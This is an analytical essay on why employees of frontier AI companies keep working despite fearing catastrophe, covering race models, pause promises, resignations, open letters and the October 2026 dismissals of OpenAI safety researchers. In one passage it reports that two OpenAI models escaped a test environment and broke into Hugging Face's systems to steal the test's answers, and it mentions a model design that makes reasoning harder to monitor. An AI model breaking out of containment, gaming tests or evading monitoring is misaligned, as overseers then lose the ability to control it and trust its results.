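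Founders can claim a larger benefit than employees. If the total risk were 20% without a careful company and 10% with one in the lead, founding one with a 40% chance of leading would cut the risk by four percentage points. But founders also add a competitor to the race, which will probably speed it up more than adding staff to an existing company would.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how additional competitors might affect a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

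Taking a little less care makes a team more likely to win, but also makes a disaster more likely if it does. How far a team will go depends on what the model calls enmity, or *e*. Enmity is 0 if the team doesn't mind who succeeds first and 1 if it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each team cuts its precautions until a further cut would cost as much as it gains. At that point, with *n* teams:

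probability of disaster = 1 − µ / (*e* × *n*)

If µ is at least as large as the enmity *e* multiplied by the number of teams *n*, every team takes full precautions and the probability of disaster is zero. With µ = 1 and the maximum enmity, the probability is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. Halving the enmity reduces the probability to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

Someone who founds a company because they distrust the leader increases the number of competitors (*n*) and may well increase the enmity between them (*e*). Musk's emails about DeepMind suggest that his *e* was close to 1. Herbst (2026) makes a similar point about the industry today in *The Clause That Can't Fire*, arguing that the companies race mainly because they fear each other.

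The model also implies that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds, in a later model, that this knowledge can make teams either safer or less safe. Rivals who discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while those who discover they are close cut corners on safety.

None of this refutes the founders' argument, because Armstrong and his colleagues gave every team the same preferences. Their model therefore leaves out the company the founders promised, one that cares more about safety than its rivals do. In one version of the model, where each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can even reduce the danger if skill matters much more than risk-taking.

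A more recent model, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), does include speed. In it, three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, taking 18 months and running a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule set one pace for all three, the same progress would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a hypothetical scenario and adjusted the strength of competition until the model produced a race at that speed. In the cases Gan calculated, adding companies increased the total risk even when each company devoted less of its computing power to making AI more capable.

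According to a LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT in November 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a product. The industry soon abandoned its more gradual approach. Anthropic was holding Claude back at the time, so it seems to have sped up its rival without releasing anything. This is a second-hand account of a single decision, and OpenAI would presumably have released a chatbot before long anyway. Still, it makes it difficult to defend the claim that a careful company's entry hardly affects the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more generally that racing makes opponents more likely to race. People who say that their rivals will race regardless may be ignoring their own effect on those rivals.

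### The case for being at the frontier

The companies' best defence is that safety researchers need the most capable models. Anthropic gives four reasons. Some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers using written principles. Researchers also need to learn how these methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody has to produce convincing evidence of it, and Anthropic expects that to require large models. The company acknowledges that this work could speed up the deployment of dangerous AI, but argues that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

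These companies also argue that a leading company can influence the others by example. OpenAI made this argument in 2018, writing that it had to be "on the cutting edge" because advocacy alone would not be enough. Some evidence supports it. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied developing more capable models to stronger safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks, and in 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish theirs. A university department could not easily have set that example, because it had no frontier model to apply such a policy to.

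Critics reply that safety researchers need access to frontier models, but don't need to build them first or sell them. Governments could require companies to give outside researchers that access. A company that trains its own frontier models has to pay for them, so it needs investors and customers, who expect it to keep up with its competitors. Safety research can also speed up the race. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models both better behaved and more valuable. Anthropic notes that researchers often debate whether this was "really" safety research, and believes it was.

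A company may also use its influence to weaken rules. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to amend a safety bill by removing provisions that would have let the state act before any harm occurred. After they amended it, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

The research defence is strongest for people who use frontier models to study safety. An engineer whose job is to make the next model train faster can use it only indirectly, by arguing that their work funds their colleagues' safety research and keeps it relevant. That may be true, but the engineer also has to take into account that their work speeds up AI development.

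### Promises to stop

In its charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate precautions. It made an unusually specific promise to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting that project. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

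OpenAI deserves credit for naming in advance a stopping point that would be painful. But OpenAI itself would judge which rivals were value-aligned and safety-conscious. Its founders had started the company because they didn't trust the leader, and people who distrust a rival will rarely judge it safe. The promise also placed no limit on OpenAI when OpenAI was ahead. OpenAI doesn't appear to have applied it to any rival.

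In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles under five headings in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). They don't include the charter's promise to stop and assist, as Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) reported. The charter was still on OpenAI's website after that, so the company hadn't withdrawn the promise. Altman writes that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is broader than the old promise, because it could apply even while OpenAI was ahead. It is also vaguer, because it doesn't specify a trigger or commit OpenAI to giving up its own project. Altman promises to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change, but he doesn't explain there why the old promise is missing.

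In 2023, Anthropic promised that if the evidence showed nobody could make advanced AI safe, it would provide that evidence and urge the world's institutions to prevent such AI from being developed. Until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary, it would act as though making advanced AI safe might be impossible. It admitted that the signs of this might be sudden and hard to spot, and its statement gave no threshold for recognizing them.

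In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, Thompson (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly urged a global pause and that OpenAI's Altman has said he supports plans to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,000 people, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to warn that AI development could accelerate beyond human understanding or control. Thompson observes that most of the signatories then went back to work on more powerful AI.

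They can do this without contradicting themselves, because someone may believe both that all the companies should slow down together and that slowing down alone would achieve little. Gan's model partly supports the second belief. When one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets some of the benefit but much less than under a common rule. Amodei's calls for a pause are also close to what Anthropic said it would do, although it has kept building in the meantime.

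On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast the companies develop AI.

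## What staff at frontier AI companies say about staying

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large amount of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, adding that both were racing to build AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic replied publicly that he was right about the danger.

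### Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" within this decade. In the same post, reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he added that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but express fear in private. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Coxon thought that staff at OpenAI, one of his two employers, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said that staff at Anthropic, the other, understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

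Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He replied that Jacob was correct, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

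Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were generally more concerned. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He and Jacob Coxon disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei had just written in a published essay that a slower pace "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

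Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, suggests why people with the same belief made different choices. In this account, they all saw that any company that stops alone leaves the field to whoever worries least, but Hubinger decided that this was a good enough reason to keep working and Coxon decided that it was not. This explanation is plausible, but it is a journalist's interpretation. Hubinger's reply gave his view of the risk without explaining why he stays, and Marks explained why companies keep building, not why he works for one.

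Their jobs may explain part of the difference. For someone who believes that AI could kill everyone, whether to quit still depends on how much their own work adds to the danger or reduces it. Coxon's work made models more capable, while Hubinger and Marks study how to make them safe. All three could agree on the risk and on how each job affects it, and still consistently reach different decisions.

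But other people in Coxon's line of work stayed. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, had written in July that a rapid acceleration in capabilities "might be dangerous for society". David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, felt "quite afraid" of any path without a negotiated slowdown soon. Both were commenting on an open letter they had signed, as had Coxon and Hubinger. Their comments appear in a list that akrolsmir (2026) copied to the code-sharing site GitHub.

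Pretraining staff can also say that their work contributes to safety. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers need more powerful AI to make later AI safe. This argument can justify building each new model to help control the one after it. It gives researchers a point at which to stop only if they can tell when a model's safety work is no longer trustworthy. Pachocki also called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for binding rules on the pace of development. Nolan reports that OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

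Coxon's complaint about Anthropic was mostly a prediction. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. The "if not us, someone worse" argument is much less comforting to a person who doubts that the competitors are as dangerous as colleagues fear.

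He resigned after about four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares would have vested. If he had timed his resignation for money, he would have waited. He still held equity in OpenAI, so he hadn't given up everything he had earned in AI, but he said he was leaving the industry altogether.

Coxon knew about the danger before he took either job, so ignorance can't explain why he joined. *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026) traces his concern to school, where he read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on how a rogue AI could threaten humanity's existence. Will DePue, a former colleague, called him a "normal researcher". Some people find the risk intolerable from the start and never apply, but Coxon came to find it intolerable only later.

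Critics suspect that such warnings are marketing. They say Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them. Anthropic was about to offer its shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. But saying that the company has no plan for its central safety problem is an odd way to promote it. The statement also carried a commercial risk, because David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, responded to Coxon's posts by calling for Anthropic to pause the share sale until somebody had investigated.

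Researchers who sincerely believe their work is dangerous can still be wrong. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone.

### What a 10% chance means

People in the industry call a figure like Hubinger's a "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects several others. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%.

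These people weren't all answering the same question. Hubinger meant the death of every human within ten years, while Amodei's phrase has no time limit and could cover many lesser disasters, so someone could accept both numbers without contradiction.

The wording of a question can change how much risk researchers report. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in general, not specifically staff at frontier AI companies. The typical answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. It rose to 10% when the question was specifically about this happening because humanity lost control of advanced AI. Logically, the second figure shouldn't be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome.

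By Pearl Buck's account, Arthur Compton set a limit in 1942 of three in a million on the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Hubinger's figure is more than 30,000 times that limit. Physicists could calculate whether ignition was possible, but no comparable calculation exists for superintelligence, and Hubinger was giving a personal judgement.

Axios similarly writes that inside an AI company, a 10% risk can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while almost nobody outside would accept those odds from a plane or a drug. But uncertainty is a poor reason to be reassured, just as it would be a poor reason for an engineer to let a bus cross a bridge that might not hold.

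Someone can also give a p(doom) without saying what they would do about it. In his post, Hubinger didn't say how high his p(doom) would have to go before he left, or how much he thought his own work lowered it. Without those two numbers, an outsider can't tell whether his p(doom) affects his decision to stay.

### Interviews about automated AI research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 people invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They feared that AI systems able to do this research would build better successors, which would build better ones still, until people could no longer follow or control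 the process.

Only seven of the 25 participants worked at a frontier AI company, so the figure of 20 out of 25 is not an estimate of how many staff at these companies think this. Four had left one, nine were academics (five of them doctoral students), three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The team also used publications, workshops, professional contacts and recommendations from other participants to find people who had already shown an interest in the subject. Most of those invited didn't take part.

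All seven participants at frontier companies said that they discussed these scenarios regularly at work and that their company encouraged it. One had been impressed that leaders "are aware of these worries and talk openly about them". An academic, by contrast, said that anyone who raised such ideas in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A taboo on the subject therefore cannot explain why the seven company employees stay. Open discussion may make it easier for employees to object, but it may also reassure them that responsible people are dealing with the problem. The interviews don't show which effect is stronger.

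The interviewers began by asking what had brought each person to their work and what motivated them, but the published results don't include the answers. They had no standard question about how much control participants felt they had, although a few remarks bear on it. One company researcher compared self-improving AI to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole, because they couldn't see what lay beyond it. Another expected the government to step in if a company kept such a system to itself, saying "the FBI would raid them". In 17 of the 25 interviews, people worried that AI development would outpace human ability to understand or control it.

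In these remarks, companies and governments make the decisions and researchers watch. This doesn't show that the researchers felt powerless, because the interviewers had asked them to predict what organizations would do. Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at coding and research for their own use. If they are right, employees may soon matter more, because they would be among the few people able to see a danger and object to it.

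Participants disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One company researcher thought that any threshold chosen now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might cross it without anything terrible happening. Another said that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". A forecaster at a nonprofit said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger people are worried about.

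This objection to fixed rules is serious, and it also applies to a stopping point that an employee names in advance. One former company researcher described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That trustworthiness is a good reason to have one for someone who doubts their own judgement under pressure.

Company researchers were also more likely than academics to see a clear path to automated AI research. One participant said this was because people inside the companies had watched earlier objections "turn out to be false". Participants at the companies also said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the companies. More sceptical participants said that companies answerable to investors had an incentive to exaggerate. All three explanations could be true, and a single round of interviews couldn't separate them.

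### What people say off the record

Jasmine Sun, a writer who covers the culture of AI in San Francisco, asked researchers at frontier AI companies directly why they build something they fear. She described these journalistic interviews on the 80,000 Hours podcast. She would talk off the record for an hour with a researcher, who might be a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger, and ask how they thought AI would affect the world. When she described her method, she didn't say how many people she had interviewed, and she mostly conveyed their reasons in her own words.

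Sun asked the researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school and doesn't think much about AI. Most said they had no idea. Whatever their politics, they expected AI to displace a great many workers within a few years. Sun said on the podcast that if she expected her work to destroy millions of jobs, and perhaps carry a 10% chance of killing everybody, she probably wouldn't do it. So she asked the researchers whether they felt any conflict.

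More often, staff said they stayed because they were hopeful about AI. They expected it to cure all diseases, perhaps even to make people immortal, and to make goods so cheap that nobody would have to do demeaning work. They were willing to accept the risks and disruption to achieve this.

People who really expect such benefits have a strong reason to want advanced AI but a weaker reason to want it quickly, since most of the benefits would still arrive if the companies spent ten more years on safety. The best reply is that many people now alive would die in those ten years of diseases that AI could have cured. Those deaths matter, but how much risk they justify depends partly on how much weight one gives to future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct. It also depends on who has agreed to take the risk. Researchers may choose to risk their own lives for a cure for ageing,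 but building advanced AI also risks the lives of people who haven't made that choice.

Many also believed that somebody was bound to build superintelligence. They reasoned that if Anthropic dropped out, OpenAI, Google and xAI would carry on. Sun calls this "techno-determinism", and it is the replaceability claim applied to whole companies. People could then argue from influence that if AI is coming anyway, a person who cares about human welfare can help make it safer from the inside.

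Staff could also conclude that they might as well take their share of the wealth, or "get my bag", in Sun's paraphrase. People in Silicon Valley joke that AI will leave everyone who doesn't own part of it in a "permanent underclass". Sun says that most people don't believe this literally, but she had talked with many young workers who tried to get jobs at AI companies because they feared being trapped in one. A friend studying for a doctorate at Berkeley told her that about half the cohort had decided to finish early to join AI companies.

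A high salary normally has to overcome a person's fears about the work, but with this motive, one of those fears makes the job more attractive. The more jobs someone expects AI to destroy, the more they want to own shares in the companies building it. Warnings about unemployment may therefore help those companies recruit. Warnings of extinction can't help in the same way, because shares offer no protection against it. The person Michael Nielsen met at a party, who wanted a nice house and car in the meantime, recognized this difference.

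A much smaller group didn't mind if humans lost control. At a conference workshop, one man told Sun that he worried less about what would happen to people than about "what if the monkeys are still running the show", with "monkeys" meaning humans. Another influential person said he was far more interested in what AIs would do with one another in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year. Such people don't need to rationalize the loss of human control, because they don't regard it as a harm.

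The podcast's host wondered whether this was just posturing. Sun conceded that some of it was hyperbole, but thought that jokes let people say things they otherwise couldn't. Talk accompanied by a change in conduct, as with the students who cut their doctorates short, is better evidence of a motive than a remark at a workshop. Sun didn't describe anything the two men had done because of their views.

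One person can have several of these motives, and Sun's account often doesn't separate them. Someone may stay both to make AI safer and to get rich. To find out which matters more, a researcher would need a case where the two conflict, such as an employee who has lost faith in the company's safety work but must wait another year for shares.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The open letter that Coxon and Hubinger signed came out on 28 July 2026, a week after staff had gained a new reason to worry. Two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed environment during an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers.

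In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signers linked their fear of losing control to the automation of AI research, which they thought might be close. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

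The AI workers who signed the letter described in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) did not ask any company to slow down now or promise to do anything themselves. The letter doesn't mention extinction. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later.

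The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised this restraint because it let people sign without agreeing about how great the danger was or when to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, objected to the opening sentence, which says a better future with AI "is not guaranteed". He compared the signers to engineers who think a bridge may well collapse and announce that better commutes are not guaranteed. Mowshowitz is probably right that fewer people would have signed a blunter letter, but the moderate wording makes each signature weaker evidence of what the signer believes.

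Andrew Trask compared the number of signers on the first evening with the number of employees on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz published the results:

| Employer | Share who signed | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The figures are rough. Trask counted signers by searching the web page for company names. The letter lists everyone at Google together, including a security officer at Google Cloud, so the true share for DeepMind is probably lower. The employee totals presumably include salespeople and recruiters as well as researchers. Meta had another 62 signers in akrolsmir's copy from the same day. Willison reported 1,324 signers in all by early August, and there were roughly 1,400 by September.

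More than nine in ten employees at each company had not signed when Trask counted. This doesn't show whether they agreed with the letter, since many had probably not seen it yet, and others may dislike petitions or distrust the government. Coxon's remark that OpenAI's staff have not taken in the stakes suggests that many of them don't think about the question much. OpenAI's lower share of signers is consistent with this, but it would also be lower if OpenAI employed proportionately more people in sales, or if the organizers had contacted fewer of its staff.

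Senior people were much more likely to sign, which matches what Marks said about seniority and concern. They may worry more because they know more about unreleased models, or because these companies' founders were worried from the start. They may also find it easier to speak. Mowshowitz thinks the organizers concentrated on well-known names. Of the 1,134 people on akrolsmir's list, 267 withheld their names, although Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the letter and Amodei had signed it. The list doesn't show whom or what those 267 were worried about.

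Seventy signers added comments, which express a much wider range of views than the letter itself. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that the industry is trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to keep them under control, and called this "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

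These people were explaining why they had signed, but some gave a reason that would also explain why they stay. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does," and Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Both may be right about companies and countries, but an engineer can leave without waiting for China to stop, so an individual's choice could still make a difference.

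Several signers drew analogies to the atomic bomb. Gao compared self-improving AI to a runaway chain reaction. Alex Zhao of OpenAI wrote that the Manhattan Project tested the bomb despite fears of igniting the atmosphere, and worried that competition with China would lead people to take similar risks with AI.

### Gaps in the evidence

None of this evidence comes from a representative sample of staff. The signers chose to sign, Field and colleagues recruited people interested in automated research, and Sun talked to people she could reach. The posts of September 2026 came from a handful of researchers, mostly in safety roles, who were willing to argue in public. Employees who rarely think about the danger, or think about it constantly but tell nobody, are unlikely to appear in any of these sources.

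Sun's conversations are the closest of these to Hugh Gusterson's research at Livermore, but they lasted an hour each, while Gusterson spent two and a half years among the people he studied. An observer who spent a long time inside a company could see how a newcomer's worries change, what people say after a failed safety test, and whether someone who objects in a meeting objects again the next month.

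A better survey would draw staff at random from every department and guarantee anonymity. Besides asking for a p(doom), it would need to ask how people think their own work changes the risk, what they have done to check, and what would make them resign.

The list of signers could be a modest start. It gives 867 names with their employers on 28 July 2026, and one of them, Coxon, resigned six weeks later. A researcher could interview the others now and follow them for several years, recording who leaves, whether they leave before or after their shares vest, and whether those who stay still want the option to slow down.

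## Dissent, resignations and dismissals at AI companies

In early 2018 Google employees learned that their company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

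Few objectors at an AI company have achieved as much. Nearly all of them protested without resigning, and they risked little by signing a letter alongside thousands of colleagues. Google also had little money to lose, as managers told staff the contract was worth about $9 million. The Pentagon moved the work to other contractors, as the replaceability claim predicts, and in February 2025 Google dropped the ban on weapons from its principles. Employees who held sit-ins in April 2024 were protesting a much larger contract, a $1.2 billion cloud deal with the Israeli government that Google shares with Amazon. Google dismissed dozens of them and kept the contract.

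### Silence in exchange for equity

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company or lose the equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to say that it existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement for departing employees, although refusing could have cost him equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. In May the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreements in Vox. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity. The Information reports that OpenAI has since removed the policy. Kokotajlo kept his equity, but he could not have known this when he refused, so his refusal is good evidence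 that he meant what he said.

Kokotajlo left OpenAI before speaking out, and the company backed down only after its non-disparagement agreements became public. The agreements also make earlier departures hard to interpret. Someone who left OpenAI in 2022 and said nothing may have had no complaint, or may have kept quiet because they needed the money. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its own severance agreements had contained promises not to criticize the company, and said it would not enforce them.

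Jan Leike resigned in the same month as the Vox article. He and Ilya Sutskever, who left at the same time, had led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but Leike said the team had been short of resources and the company's culture had grown hostile to safety work, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI*. OpenAI broke up the team within days. At the end of the month it created a Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman. Leike continued his career at Anthropic, which hired him within two weeks.

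In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism of risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

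Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. The complaint was reasonable, but the signers' main point was that confidentiality agreements kept them from giving details. A former employee did reveal that in 2022 Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it. Microsoft denied this and then admitted it, according to a letter to Altman from two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan.

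In July 2024 other whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's severance and confidentiality agreements were illegal. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) also reports that OpenAI's leaders had hurried through safety tests to release a model on time that May, despite employees' concerns. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" but admitted the launch had been stressful. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published or revised their policies for handling such complaints.

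### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

In September, a technology publication described Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design makes its reasoning steps harder for people to read, and OpenAI looked for the source of the leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), summarizing Wall Street Journal reporting, security staff asked the three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that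 the staff found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research.

OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it dismissed all broke clear rules on sensitive information. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose what each person had done (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

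Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking the design and say the article harmed their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs. Korbak says a manager told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni had been negotiating with people at other companies about keeping models' reasoning readable, and says senior managers and board members knew about the talks.

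Wang's case concerned an executive's email account that she had access to for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Both accounts could be partly true. The three say they never gave outsiders confidential information, but their letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He and OpenAI may disagree about which details were sensitive. The letter adds that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI also had reason to be nervous, because one of its engineers had been arrested weeks before the dismissals on suspicion of bugging a meeting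 room. Wang's dismissal is the hardest to explain if her account is complete, but OpenAI has not published the evidence that would show whether her account is complete.

The lack of explanation matters even if OpenAI is right about the facts. Employees who don't know exactly which rule a colleague broke may stop talking to outside safety experts altogether to avoid breaking it themselves, and Korbak and colleagues say that people at OpenAI are already afraid. In April 2024, OpenAI had similarly dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher over alleged leaks. The Decoder noted at the time that nobody outside the company knew what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner says it was a harmless brainstorming document that he had shown to three outside researchers.

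Korbak, Wang and Balesni had raised concerns inside OpenAI before they lost their jobs, but they and the company disagree about whether that was the reason. Their letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to stop making models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to continue a pause on training and testing its most capable models until independent oversight was in place, and requested answers by 13 November.

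Constantin describes another case of voice, taken from the lawmakers' letter. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. At the end of October, OpenAI said that it had replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. The break-in, rather than the employees' warning, seems to have persuaded OpenAI to improve its monitoring.

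### How departures change a workforce

When objectors resign or are dismissed, the mix of views in the remaining workforce changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 1,000 employees and 300 of them worry that its work could cause a catastrophe. Each year, 30% of the worried employees and 10% of the others leave. The company replaces everyone who leaves, and 15% of the replacements are worried.

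| Year | Worried at the start | Worried who leave | Others who leave | Worried replacements | Worried at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 90 | 70 | 24 | 234 |
| 2 | 234 | 70 | 77 | 22 | 186 |
| 3 | 186 | 56 | 81 | 21 | 151 |

Over three years, the share of staff who are worried falls from 30% to about 15%, though nobody has changed their mind. Someone who surveyed the staff at the start and end might conclude that working there makes people complacent. If the rates stayed the same, the share would eventually settle at just under 6%.

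Most of the fall in the worried share comes from the departures. If 30% of the replacements were worried, as in the original staff, the share would still drop to 20%. If everyone left at the same 10% rate and only the hiring differed, it would drop to 26%.

Hiring matters more in a company that is growing fast, as the frontier AI companies have been. If this company also doubled in size in the first year, and 15% of the extra recruits were worried, it would end the year with 384 worried people out of 2,000. More employees would be worried than before, so more could sign an open letter, but their share of the staff would have fallen to 19%.

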